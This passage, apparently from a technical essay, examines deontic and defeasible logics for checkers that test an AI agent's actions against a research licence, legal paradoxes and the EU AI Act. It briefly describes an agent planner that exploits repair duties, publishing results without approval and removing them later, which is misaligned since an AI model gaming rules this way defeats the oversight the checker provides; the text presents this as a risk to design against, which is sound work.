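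- Ambiguity propagation passes the doubt on. The claim that the licence ended has support, so the last rule still counts as an opponent and nothing beats it. The permission fails. The general ban fails too, because the permission is stronger than the ban and still opposes it. The checker has no answer and should refer the action to a human.

The same logs and norms thus lead to a permit under blocking and a referral under propagation. Blocking settles the doubt by applying the underlying general rule, which here is the licence holder's permission. If the logs disagreed about whether the licensor had approved publication, the underlying rule would be the ban on publishing, and blocking would lead to a refusal. Propagation is safer for an agent whose actions are hard to undo, but it leads to more referrals.

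Applying either blocking or propagation to the whole rulebook can give odd results. Governatori and Maher imagine a trial with two equally reliable pieces of evidence, one indicating that the defendant was responsible and the other that the defendant was not. Responsibility leads to a finding of guilt, and otherwise the law presumes innocence. A defendant who is not guilty receives compensation for the accusation, and otherwise there is none. Under blocking, the engine concludes that the defendant is not guilty and awards compensation, although the evidence did not clear the defendant. Under propagation, it reaches no conclusion about guilt or compensation.

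They solve this by annotating the condition of the compensation rule so that innocence must be proved under propagation, while the engine decides about compensation under blocking. Innocence cannot be proved under propagation, so the default of no compensation applies. Governatori had earlier linked the settings to standards of proof, with propagation corresponding to proof beyond reasonable doubt and blocking to the preponderance of evidence, the standard used in many civil cases. Governatori and Rotolo extend the annotations to obligations and permissions, so an encoder could require the stricter standard only where a mistake would be serious.

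When one norm requires an act and an equally strong norm forbids it, a third norm may apply only if the act is permitted. The engine then needs a way to handle the question of whether it is. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, consider three options: both the act and its omission are permitted, neither is, or the question has no answer. They choose the first for legal reasoning, partly because a judge has to decide the case. That reason carries less weight for agents, because a runtime check can leave the question unanswered and pass it to a person.

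### Where priorities come from

DDL takes the superiority relation as given, so the priorities have to come from the law. Lawyers traditionally use three principles to set them. A more specific rule prevails over a more general one (*lex specialis*), a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a higher-ranking rule over a lower-ranking one (*lex superior*), as a constitution prevails over a statute. If the encoder records the date and rank of each norm, software can work out many of the priorities.

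Specificity is harder to compute. Article 1 is easy because the permission has a condition and the ban has none, so the permission covers the narrower case. The conflict between Articles 2 and 4 is less clear. In Robaldo and co-authors' SPINdle version, the ban on publishing applies whenever an evaluation has taken place. The duty to publish also requires a commission, which makes it look more specific. But the text of Article 2 forbids publishing *without the licensor's approval*. If lack of approval is added as a condition of the ban, neither norm is more specific than the other, because a licensee can lack approval without having a commission, or have a commission without lacking approval. Date and rank don't help, since both articles belong to the same contract. If a program compared the rules' conditions, its result would depend as much on how the encoder wrote them as on the law.

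The principles can also disagree. In 2019 the Italian government banned the *Sea-Watch 3*, a ship carrying migrants rescued at sea, from Italian ports. The captain, Carola Rackete, entered the port of Lampedusa anyway, and the police arrested her. The ban was newer than the treaties on rescue at sea and concerned this ship in particular, so it took priority by date and specificity, but the treaties took priority by rank. Governatori and Rotolo report that a judge ordered Rackete's release on the grounds that the international law of the sea required her actions and prevails over a government decree.

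Norms of equal rank may have no such tie-breaker. Suppose a statute from 2015 forbids publishing security tests of medical devices, and a statute from 2025 allows anyone to publish tests of any product. The later rule permits publication, but the more specific one forbids it. Courts often presume that a general statute leaves earlier special rules in force, but the legislature may have intended otherwise. Ranking the two principles is therefore a legal decision, which a lawyer must make and record before software can apply them.

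If the person encoding the rules enters both priorities, one for each principle, the priorities form a loop. Each rule then overrides the other, and the engine proves both the permission and the ban. Governatori and colleagues rule out this contradiction by requiring that priorities contain no loops, so the software should check for loops whenever somebody adds a priority.

### Superiority relations and negation as failure

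Prolog and answer set programming, two styles of logic programming, can express exceptions without a list of priorities. They use negation as failure, which treats a statement as false because the engine cannot prove it. Article 1 then looks like this:

```
forbidden(evaluate)   if not exception_1b
exception_1b          if holds_licence
permitted(evaluate)   if holds_licence
```

Robaldo and co-authors, who encoded the licence for several reasoners, needed four special predicates like `exception_1b`, one for each norm that overrides another. A superiority relation replaces these with four lines of priorities. They found the priorities simpler to write, and they expect lawyers to lose track of which exception predicate belongs to which rule as a rulebook grows. Each new exception predicate also requires adding another "not" to the general rule. Programmers can avoid that edit by giving each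 general rule a single catch-all exception predicate, but they still have to remember to connect every exception to it.

Mistakes also have different effects in the two approaches. If the author of the rules above forgets the words "if not exception_1b", a licence holder's evaluation is both forbidden and permitted, and nothing warns the user unless somebody has written a check. If an author using DDL forgets the priority, neither conclusion follows. Both results are wrong, but only the first can lead software to act on one of two contradictory conclusions.

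Language models that translate law into rules also tend to put exceptions in the wrong place. Horner and colleagues had several models translate an Australian code on how telephone companies handle complaints into DDL. In one output, a company may close a complaint if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three clauses. The same output limits the general ban on closing complaints to cases where none of these four grounds holds. Horner and colleagues mark this down because a ban on closing any complaint would have been enough.

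The developers of PROLEG changed their notation for the sake of lawyers. PROLEG is a reasoning system built on Prolog by Ken Satoh and colleagues, and it follows a theory from Japanese civil litigation about how judges decide when evidence is missing. One party has to prove the conditions of a general rule, and the other has to prove any exception. An exception that nobody proves counts as false. The first version of PROLEG expressed exceptions with negation as failure. Lawyers and law students who worked with it found this hard to use, so the developers introduced a separate statement for exceptions. In PROLEG, Article 1 is roughly:

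```
forbidden(evaluate) <= licensee.
permitted(evaluate) <= holds_licence.

exception(forbidden(evaluate), permitted(evaluate)).
```

The general rule no longer contains a "not", and each line corresponds to something a lawyer can find in the contract or infer from it. PROLEG's explanations also take the form of an imaginary dispute in which the plaintiff proves a claim and the defendant raises defences. This format suits an auditor who wants to know why an agent's action went ahead.

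Between 2009 and 2022, more than 60 law graduates wrote PROLEG solutions to questions from the Japanese bar examination, and the developers say the graduates could start after a few weeks of training. This is good evidence that lawyers can learn the notation, but weaker evidence that they make fewer mistakes with it than with the alternatives. The developers acknowledge that they have run no psychological experiments.

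An exception in PROLEG cancels a conclusion whichever rule produced it, while a priority in DDL ranks one particular rule above another. Without the exception, PROLEG proves both that the evaluation is forbidden and that it is permitted, whereas DDL without the priority proves neither.

### New facts still remove conclusions

In *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo (2026) makes a stronger claim for superiority relations, that they "allow rules to remain monotonic" because they avoid negation as failure. A logic is monotonic if adding a fact never removes a conclusion, and this does not hold for Article 1. Without a licence, the engine proves that the agent must not evaluate the product. Adding the fact that the licensee holds a licence removes that conclusion, even though the rules and the priority between them stay the same.

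The engine still uses negation, even though the written rules no longer contain it. In a presentation of PROLEG, Satoh translates the language into ordinary Prolog, where a rule with two exceptions becomes a single rule ending in "not E1, not E2". Prolog can also be translated back into PROLEG, so the two notations can express the same things. Governatori and Maher write the proof procedure of defeasible logic as a logic program, which uses negation to test whether a proof has failed.

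Robaldo's own system works the same way. It stores norms and facts as linked data, in the format of the Semantic Web. In its main example, patients must pay for medicine that a doctor prescribes. The payment is waived for medicines above £50, but people who are not UK nationals don't get the waiver unless they are refugees. A doctor prescribes a medicine costing £100 to John, who is British, to Pedro, who is Spanish, and to Irina, a refugee from Ukraine. The rules first create an obligation to pay for all three. Further rules record which exceptions apply, and a final pair of rules labels Pedro's obligation "Active" and the other two "Inactive".

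The rule for the label "Active" assigns it to obligations and exceptions that have no active exception against them. It checks this with two nested "NOT EXISTS" tests, a form of negation as failure. If we learn that Pedro is also a refugee, the earlier conclusion that his obligation is active should no longer hold. Robaldo notes that the method fails if exceptions form a loop, since an obligation could then receive both labels.

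The claim is right about the individual norms. An encoder can write each one without a "not", and in Robaldo's system an overridden obligation stays in the data with a label, so an auditor can see that it existed and which exception defeated it. Robaldo also objects that negation as failure can make results depend on the order of the rules. This is true of engines that fire rules one after another but, as he acknowledges, not of answer set programming. His own system still depends on order in that it has to find all the exceptions before it assigns labels. Its rules add statements and never delete any, so if a checker added Pedro's refugee status to the finished data, the old label "Active" would remain. The checker would have to discard the labels and compute them again.

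An agent can therefore lose a permission when new facts arrive, even if the rules stay the same. Di Florio and colleagues study which conclusions new facts cannot overturn. They extend the Australian credit example with a rule that bans insolvent people from credit activities. Explaining that the activity is permitted because the person holds a licence is unstable, since learning that the person is insolvent would overturn it. Explaining that it is forbidden because the person is insolvent is stable, since under their rules no further fact could defeat it.

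Checking whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, so every known method can, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computing the current verdict is much easier. Governatori and colleagues show that for rules without variables, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook. Rerunning the check before each action is therefore more practical than working out how long an earlier permit will remain valid.

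## Paradoxes of obligation and duties that follow a violation

If an agent has published test results without approval, the legal check must record the breach and require the agent to take the results down. The duty to take them down is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force because somebody has violated another obligation. If fulfilling it also legally compensates for the violation, it is a compensatory obligation.

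The proof procedure described so far decides which rule prevails when two rules conflict, but not what else follows from an obligation or what an agent must do after violating one. Philosophers have studied both questions through paradoxes, small examples in which a plausible logic gives an absurd answer. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) describes them as sanity checks for existing logics and motivation for developing new ones. They are just as useful for testing a checker.

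### Standard deontic logic

McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of the field, date deontic logic as a discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. The best-known system is standard deontic logic (SDL). It adds the operator O, "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic, along with three principles:

```
Necessitation   if A is a theorem, then O A is a theorem
K               O(A → B) → (O A → O B)
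D               O A → not O not-A
```

The arrow means "if ... then", and a theorem is a statement that can be proved by logic alone. By K, if A → B and A are both obligatory, then B is obligatory too. By D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

One way to picture SDL is to imagine ideal situations, in which everybody obeys every norm. Something is obligatory if it happens in all of them. Axiom D holds because SDL assumes at least one ideal situation exists.

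Necessitation and K together imply that if B follows logically from A, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory. I will call this the consequence rule. It holds because if A → B is a theorem, then O(A → B) is a theorem by Necessitation, and O A → O B follows by K.

### Mail the letter or burn it

Ross's paradox uses only the consequence rule. Suppose you ought to mail a letter.

```
1. O mail                    norm
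2. mail → (mail or burn)     theorem
3. O(mail or burn)           from 1 and 2, consequence rule
```

You can fulfil the obligation in line 3 by burning the letter.

Article 4 of the licence requires an evaluator with a commission to publish the results. From this, SDL derives a duty to publish the results or delete them. If the agent deletes them, a checker that logs every derived obligation will record one violation and one fulfilled duty. SDL derives a similar duty with any other action in place of "delete", so the log could contain any number of fulfilled duties. A supervisor who measured compliance as the share of duties fulfilled would then give a high score to an agent that had destroyed the results.

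One defence of SDL is that line 3 is a weak claim. Every ideal situation includes mailing the letter, so every ideal situation includes mailing it or burning it. Burning it still violates line 1. On this view the logic is fine, and the mistake is to treat each derived statement as a separate duty. A checker should therefore count violations and fulfilments only against the duties that the norms themselves impose.

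Dropping the consequence rule would block the paradox, but Prakken and Sergot argue in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that we need at least a restricted form of it. We have to be able to infer from a duty not to kill that killing by strangling is also forbidden. Likewise, a ban on publishing has to cover a post on the company blog.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help:

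1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

There is nothing contradictory about this story. Jones has failed in his duty, and he should at least not raise false hopes. But a direct translation into SDL leads to a contradiction:

```
1. O go                      norm
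2. O(go → tell)              norm
3. not-go → O not-tell       norm
4. not-go                    fact
5. O go → O tell             from 2, by K
6. O tell                    from 1 and 5
7. O not-tell                from 3 and 4
8. not O not-tell            from 6, by D
```

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The derivation treats Jones as if he both will and won't do his duty, because line 6 depends on what he would do in an ideal situation and line 7 depends on what he actually does.

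The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* examines several quick repairs, using a similar story about a broken promise. We could write the second norm as go → O tell, like the third. But an if-then statement with a false condition is true in ordinary logic, so the norm would then follow from the fact that Jones does not go. We could instead write the third norm as O(not-go → not-tell). That follows from line 1 alone, and so does O(not-go → tell), so the norm no longer gives Jones any guidance once he has stayed at home. Dropping D doesn't help much either. Lines 6 and 7 are then consistent, but two contradictory duties still make everything obligatory in such a logic.

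### A duty to have published

The licence has no norm like Chisholm's second sentence, but SDL still derives a contradiction from it. The reason is that nobody can remove results without having published them. *Smart Contract Design Meets State Machine Synthesis* (2019), which turns the same licence into a program that monitors the two parties, includes a formula that rules out removal before publication. With that link in place, and no approval from the licensor, the derivation is:

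```
1. O not-publish             norm
2. publish → O remove        norm
3. publish                   fact
4. remove → publish          meaning of "remove"
5. O remove                  from 2 and 3
6. O publish                 from 4 and 5, consequence rule
7. not O not-publish         from 6, by D
```

Lines 1 and 7 contradict each other. According to line 6, the agent that broke the ban ought to have broken it, since otherwise there would be nothing to remove.

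An encoder could avoid the contradiction by leaving out line 4 and treating "publish" and "remove" as unrelated words. The checker would then accept a log in which the agent removed something it had never published.

A better solution is to specify when each duty is in force. Suppose the agent publishes results at nine o'clock and must remove them by eleven. The ban on publishing at nine is in force at nine, and the duty to remove the results by eleven is in force at ten. The consequence rule still implies, at ten, that the agent ought to have published at nine. This sounds odd but is harmless, because temporal logics of this kind treat everything that can no longer be changed as obligatory. The obligation holds at ten, so it does not contradict the ban in force at nine.

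Prakken and Sergot point out that dates leave another problem unsolved. Suppose you ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and, later, to pay your taxes. If you miss the party, the futures that were ideal before it are no longer possible, so the logic needs a new set of ideal futures. You should still pay your taxes in all of them, but the dates don't guarantee this. Likewise, the encoder of the licence has to make sure that an agent is still forbidden to publish comments after it has published without approval.

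### The white fence

Assigning the duties different times does not work when both apply at the same moment. In a paradox by James Forrester, you must not kill, but if you do kill, you must kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so in SDL the duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill. The second duty cannot be assigned a later time, because the killing and the gentle killing are the same act.

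Prakken and Sergot give a less bloody version, with rules for holiday cottages:

1. A cottage must not have a fence.
2. If it has one, the fence must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

If an inland cottage has a fence at noon, the rules require both that there be no fence at noon and that the fence be white at noon. A white fence is a fence, so in SDL the duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. An agent could face the same kind of conflict if its rulebook banned personal data in reports but also required any personal data in a report to be encrypted.

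The third rule is an exception that lifts the ban on fences, while the second is a contrary-to-duty obligation that leaves it in force, even though both rules are conditional and concern cottages with fences. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has therefore done nothing wrong. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence has obeyed the second rule but still owes any fine for breaking the first.

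An encoder who overlooks the difference might turn the second rule into an exception, "a white fence is allowed". The checker would then give these results:

| Cottage | Correct result | Result with "a white fence is allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | complied | complied |
| Inland, white fence | ban violated, colour duty fulfilled | complied |
| Inland, brown fence | ban and colour duty violated | ban violated |
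| By the sea, brown fence | complied | complied |

In the second row, the checker no longer detects a violation, so no fine applies. In the third row, it still detects the violation but no longer reports that the owner must paint the fence. The worst mistake is that the checker would approve a white fence for an inland cottage if the owner asked before building it. The same encoding of the licence would allow the agent to publish results without approval as long as it removes them within 24 hours, so it could publish them every morning and take them down every evening.

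Hatschka and colleagues note that a fence by the sea need not be white, so the exception for such fences must cancel the contrary-to-duty obligation to make a fence white as well as the ban on fences. If the encoder makes that obligation apply whenever there is a fence, a brown fence by the sea counts as a violation. It should apply only when the fence violates the ban.

The eight norms given earlier for the licence have this flaw. The fifth requires the agent to remove results it published "without approval". A commissioned evaluator who has no approval must publish under the eighth norm, and would then have to remove the results under the fifth. The duty to remove should apply only if the agent violated the ban on publishing, and a commissioned evaluator does not violate it, because the commission overrides the ban.

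### Obligations that depend on a ranking of situations

SDL divides situations into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot express that a white fence is better than a brown one. Bengt Hansson and David Lewis proposed ranking situations instead. For an inland cottage, having no fence is best, a white fence comes next, and a fence of any other colour is worst.

The formula O(A | B) means that A is obligatory given B, and it is true if A holds in all the best situations in which B holds. The best situations overall have no fence, so the ban on fences is true. In the best situations with a fence, the fence is white, so O(white | fence) is also true. The two statements don't contradict each other because they concern different sets of situations.

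With this solution, we cannot conclude that the fence ought to be white just because there is a fence and O(white | fence) holds. If we could, the contradiction with the ban would return. We can draw that conclusion only if the fence has become unavoidable. A checker based on this logic therefore needs a record of which facts the agent can still change. If the agent has already published results, it can't change that fact, so a duty to remove them follows. If a report contains personal data but the agent hasn't sent it yet, the agent still has an unconditional duty to leave the data out.

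Prakken and Sergot insist that a firm intention does not make a fact unavoidable. This matters for agents because an agent may ask for a check after making a plan. If the checker treated the planned publication as unavoidable, it could ignore the ban on publishing and apply only the duty to remove the results.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a related logic that does take decisions into account and distinguishes ideal obligations from actual ones. If you have decided to break a promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. I think the distinction is useful after a breach, when a checker should record the ideal obligation and instruct the agent to meet the actual one. Before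 the act, the checker has to enforce the ideal obligation, whatever the agent has decided.

Ranking situations from best to worst can also hide a conflict between rules. Suppose three cottage rules have no exceptions: there must be no dog, a cottage with a dog must have a warning sign, and there must be no sign. Anyone who keeps a dog will break a rule about signs, whether or not they put one up. In the Hansson-Lewis logic the three rules are consistent, because the best situations have neither a dog nor a sign and the best situations with a dog have a sign. Prakken and Sergot regard the rules as inconsistent on a natural reading and look for ways to make the logic detect this. Until it does, a checker that uses it will miss conflicts that arise only after a violation.

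### Input/output logic

In the input/output logic of David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and an obligation, rather than a statement that can be true or false in some situation. The logic takes facts as input and returns the obligations whose conditions they satisfy. *Reasoning for Legal AI* (2019), a journal issue edited by Livio Robaldo and van der Torre, describes such logics as norm-based because they evaluate obligations against a set of norms instead of a set of possible situations.

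The two rules for inland cottages become:

```
(always, no fence)
(fence,  white fence)
```

If the input is that there is a fence, both norms apply, and the output requires both no fence and a white fence. Makinson and van der Torre therefore add a consistency check, which sets aside norms until the output no longer contradicts the input. Here it sets aside the ban, because "no fence" contradicts the input. The remaining output is that the fence must be white.

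This shows the owner what to do now, and the method works directly on the written norms, so nobody has to construct a ranking of situations. But the final output omits the violated ban, so a checker that stores only this output has no record of the violation. To detect it, the checker must also run the norms without the consistency check and compare the result with the facts. If several norms conflict, there may be more than one way to restore consistency, and someone must decide how to choose among them. Ross's paradox also remains, because the standard versions of the logic add the logical consequences of each obligation to the output.

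### A duty and its repairs in one rule

The operator ⊗ combines a duty and its repairs in a single norm. Governatori and Rotolo introduced it in a preliminary study, *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations*, and published a fuller version in *Logic of Violations* (2006). The expression *a* ⊗ *b* ⊗ *c* means that *a* is obligatory. If the agent violates *a*, then *b* is obligatory and repairs the violation. If the agent also violates *b*, then *c* is obligatory and repairs that violation.

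A later article by the two authors in *Reasoning for Legal AI* gives the example of an invoice. The buyer must pay within seven days, and a buyer who misses the deadline must pay the amount plus interest. Under the article's rules, a later duty in the chain comes into force only when the conditions of the norm hold, every earlier duty was in force, and the agent violated each of them. If an exception defeats the first duty, none of the later ones can arise.

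In the notation used earlier for defeasible deontic logic, Article 2 of the licence becomes:

```
ban:       ⇒ O (not-publish ⊗ remove)
approval:  licensor-approved ⇒ P publish

approval > ban
```

The licensor must approve before the agent publishes, so a later approval does not switch the ban off for an earlier publication. Without approval, there are three possible outcomes:

| Facts | Ban on publishing | Duty to remove | Outcome |
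|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has not published | fulfilled | not in force | complied |
| Agent has published and removed the results | violated | fulfilled | violated and repaired |
| Agent has published and not removed the results | violated | violated | violated |

Governatori and Rotolo call these outcomes ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal. The non-ideal outcome becomes final only when the 24 hours for removal have passed. Until then, the checker should report a violation with a repair outstanding. If the agent proposes to take the results down, the engine finds a duty to do so, and the checker allows the action, which the flat list of allow and deny lines blocked.

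If approval has been given, the permission defeats the ban, so the duty to remove never arises. The same happens for a commissioned evaluator if the encoder gives the duty to publish priority over the ban. This corrects the flaw in the fifth norm without adding a condition to it.

The operator also makes it clear when Article 5 applies. In the later version, every chain ends with ⊥, which the engine derives only if the agent has violated every duty in the chain. If we read the licence as surviving a repaired breach, it ends when the engine derives ⊥ from Article 2.

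In the later version, the engine treats a duty as violated if the facts state that it was not fulfilled, or do not state that it was. This suits a duty to pay, where no record of payment means that the buyer has not paid. Taken literally, the rule also means that an agent has violated a ban unless the facts state that it refrained. Logs usually record only what an agent did, so the software must add "not published" to the facts whenever the log contains no publication. Otherwise, the engine will require an agent that has published nothing to remove its results.

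### What the operator cannot decide

Governatori and Rotolo's original version of ⊗ avoids the contradiction about removal because its language does not allow "and", "or" or "if ... then" inside obligations. The engine therefore cannot derive a duty to have published from a duty to remove, and it cannot derive Ross's disjunction either. The disadvantage is that a ban on publishing no longer covers a blog post automatically, so the encoder has to add a constitutive rule stating that a blog post counts as publishing. This seems acceptable, since a legal rulebook needs many such rules anyway.

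A more serious difficulty is that the original system makes every contrary-to-duty obligation compensatory, so that fulfilling it repairs the violation. This happens because a rule joins separate norms, deriving *a* ⊗ *b* from "*a* is obligatory" and "if not *a*, then *b* is obligatory". The system needs the rule because an agent that violated *a* and then did *b* would otherwise count as having left its first violation unrepaired. But in Chisholm's story, the rule produces "help ⊗ not-tell", so Jones repairs his failure to help by not telling his neighbours that he is coming. In the cottage example, it makes white paint a repair for having a fence, although the fine may still be due.

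Whether a later duty repairs an earlier violation depends on the law and can't be determined from the duty's logical form. I would therefore leave out the joining rule and use ⊗ only where a lawyer has confirmed that the later duty repairs the violation. The encoder can write other contrary-to-duty obligations as separate norms with the violation as their condition.

Governatori and Rotolo also describe the chain from the point of view of the person it addresses, who can logically either comply or accept the sanction. They stress that these two options are not on the same level. An agent's planner, however, might treat them as equally acceptable and choose publication followed by removal whenever that was profitable. This is the instrumental attitude of the "AI henchman" described earlier. The checker should refuse the publication and should not disclose the duty to remove until a breach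 has occurred.

Another problem appears when an engine combines duties. An agent that has published results without approval must remove them, and should not have published them. If the engine joins these duties, it derives a single duty to not publish the results and to remove them, which nobody can fulfil. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise would have a duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo solve it within defeasible deontic logic by joining duties only if none depends on a violation of another. The duty to remove the results depends on a violation of the ban on publishing them, so the engine keeps the two separate. The bans on publishing results and on publishing comments are independent, so the engine may combine them.

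*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) proves that a substantial part of the logic of ⊗ can be translated into classical modal logic, the family to which SDL belongs. Existing modal logic tools could in principle reason with that part. The public version of SPINdle, the theorem prover used in the Pac-Man experiments, does not support ⊗. The compliance checkers RuleRS and Regorous, both built on SPINdle, add it, but their source code is not public. Anyone who uses SPINdle on its own has to write extra rules for violations and repairs.

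### Duties after a violation in the EU AI Act

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) look for contrary-to-duty obligations in the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Their main example is Article 20(1). High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not meet them must immediately take corrective action to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate.

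Lawniczak puts the example into Chisholm's form:

1. High-risk systems ought to meet the requirements.
2. If a system does not meet them, its provider ought to take corrective action.
3. If a system meets them, its provider must not take corrective action.
4. The system does not meet them.

In SDL these sentences can produce the same contradiction as the story about Jones. But the third sentence is an addition, and Lawniczak acknowledges in a footnote that "need not" may be more appropriate than "must not". I think it is, because nothing in the quoted article forbids a provider from improving a system that already complies. With "need not", Chisholm's contradiction disappears. The problem with removing results remains, because a provider can bring a system into conformity only if it is out of conformity. Giving each duty a date solves this, as it did for the licence.

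The duty in Article 20(1) also depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe. A provider with good grounds to suspect a breach must act even if the system later turns out to comply, so the duty can arise without any violation. A system can also breach the requirements without giving the provider reason to suspect it. A checker must therefore store the suspicion and the breach as separate facts and not infer one from the other. The quoted text also does not say that corrective action compensates for the breach, so it gives an encoder no basis for using ⊗.

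In other articles, one party's failure creates a duty for another. Under the Act, a public notifying authority designates the notified bodies that assess whether AI systems conform to the rules. Under Article 36(4), if the authority concludes that a body no longer meets the requirements of Article 31 or is failing in its obligations, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Similarly, under Article 23(2), an importer with sufficient reason to consider that a high-risk system does not conform must not put it on the market until it does, though Lawniczak cites this article only as an example of a prohibition.

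An encoding that omits who bears each duty could put the body's duty and the authority's duty in one ⊗ chain. If the authority then withdrew the body's designation, the withdrawal would wrongly count as repairing the body's violation. Each duty therefore needs a label for the party that bears it, and an agent's checker should enforce only the duties of the agent and the people it works for.

Article 36(4) also requires the authority to investigate without delay when it has sufficient reason to consider that a body no longer meets the requirements. Lawniczak observes that under Article 30 a body must have met them before its designation. On a strict reading, a body that falls short afterwards has not violated that earlier duty, so the duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional obligation. If the requirements apply continuously, the duty to investigate is a contrary-to-duty obligation.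 The authority must investigate on either reading, but a checker should record a violation by the body only on the second.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested some of these encodings in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. SDL was adequate for Article 5, which lists prohibited AI practices. They used Carmo and Jones's logic for selected contrary-to-duty obligations, and the automated tools handled the examples correctly. Adding the parties was harder. A version with a separate obligation operator for each type of party could not express further conditions on who bears a duty. A more flexible version, which takes the party as an input, had trouble representing contrary-to-duty obligations.

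## Permissions, gaps and waivers

A legal check has to establish what an agent may do as well as what it must and must not do, and "may" has two meanings. An action is weakly permitted if no rule in force forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule expressly permits it. For example, the licensee has strong permission to evaluate the product, because Article 1 of the licence grants it, but only weak permission to do so on a Sunday, because the licence doesn't mention days.

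### Why a list of prohibitions is not enough

An engine that stores only prohibitions, and allows everything else, has only weak permissions. It can record the licensor's approval only by deleting the ban on publishing or adding an exception to it. Suppose the licensor approves publication in March and in June forbids all its licensees to publish anything about its products. Depending on the law, the licensor may be unable to withdraw its approval. But the engine has no permission rule to weigh against the new ban, so it refuses the publication. Whoever writes the rules would have to remember the approval and add an exception for it to the June ban and every later one.

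Defeasible deontic logic keeps the approval as a separate rule. When the June ban is added, it conflicts with the approval, and the engine proves neither the ban nor the permission until someone decides which rule prevails. Governatori and colleagues point out that strong permissions make sense even when nothing yet forbids the act, because they can stop future prohibitions from taking effect.

In this logic, an act is weakly permitted if the engine has refuted the prohibition of it. Suppose one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule has priority, then in an emergency the engine proves neither the prohibition nor the requirement, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. An ambulance may then enter only because the conflict was left unresolved, not because anyone decided to allow it.

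A strong permission needs a rule, and the type of rule matters. Governatori and colleagues give the example of traffic lights where U-turns are forbidden unless a sign permits them. Someone encoding the rules with only obligations could write the sign as a duty to make a U-turn, but if that duty outranks the ban, every driver who sees the sign has to turn round. A defeater, which can only block conclusions, lifts the ban without imposing a duty, but on its own it leaves only a weak permission. A permissive rule (⇒ P) also lifts the ban, and it produces a permission that other rules can use as a condition. With a small change to the definitions, defeaters can produce such a permission too.

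In this logic, anything strongly permitted or obligatory is also weakly permitted. But an obligation does not produce a strong permission, which causes a problem with Article 3 of the licence.

### When no rule applies

Suppose the agent proposes to email the test results to one colleague, and a lawyer has decided that this does not count as publishing. No article of the licence covers the email, so the verdict depends on the closure rule. The checker allows the email if the rule permits whatever is not forbidden, but blocks it if the rule refuses whatever is not permitted.

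Where no rule applies, the law usually leaves private persons free to act, although public authorities in many countries need a legal basis for what they do. Security engines usually refuse in that case, because the rule may have been left out by mistake. A wrong refusal takes away a freedom the licensee has and delays the work until a person steps in, while a wrong permit may be impossible to undo, for example if the results were confidential under a rule that nobody had encoded. For a single email, a wrong refusal is the less harmful mistake. But rulebooks don't cover most of an agent's ordinary actions, and a rule author who gets tired of refusals may write permissions so broad that they allow actions the closure rule was meant to stop.

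If a system refuses an action because no rule covers it, the log shouldn't record the refusal as a breach of a rule. AgenticRei returns "default-deny" instead of "prohibit" in such cases, and Joshi and colleagues write the closure rule as a separate line in each policy, where an auditor can find it.

The closure rule can vary by action. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, formalise both default refusal and default permission. They recommend default refusal for sensitive acts such as sharing a user's information, and default permission for simple ones such as walking or sitting.

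### Karli's medical records

In their running example, Karli tells an AI agent over time what it may do with her medical records. For each instruction, the agent stores the context in which it applies, the behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Before carrying out a plan, the agent checks whether her instructions allow it.

In the version that refuses by default, an act is permissible if a permission covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that applies in the same context defeats a permission in either of two cases:

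- It came later and covers everything that the permission covers.
- It covers the proposed act, but not everything that the permission covers. The order of the two instructions then makes no difference.

A permission therefore prevails only over an earlier ban that is at least as broad.

| Karli's instructions | Proposed act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my records; later, you may tell my husband my prescriptions | Tell him a prescription | permit |
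| You must tell my children my health conditions; later, don't share my records | Tell the children a condition | refuse |
| You may share my records; don't tell my husband my prescriptions (in either order) | Tell him a prescription | refuse |
| You may share my records; don't upset my husband (in either order) | Share a record that would upset him | refuse |

In the second row, a later general ban cancels an earlier specific instruction. That is reasonable for a patient who has become more private, but courts often presume that an earlier specific statute survives a later general one. The calculus has no priority list where an encoder could record that presumption, and it would need one to handle legislation.

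The version that permits by default treats an act as impermissible if a prohibition covers it, unless a later permission that is no broader defeats the prohibition. The two versions give the same verdicts for all four rows and differ, as intended, when no instruction covers the act.

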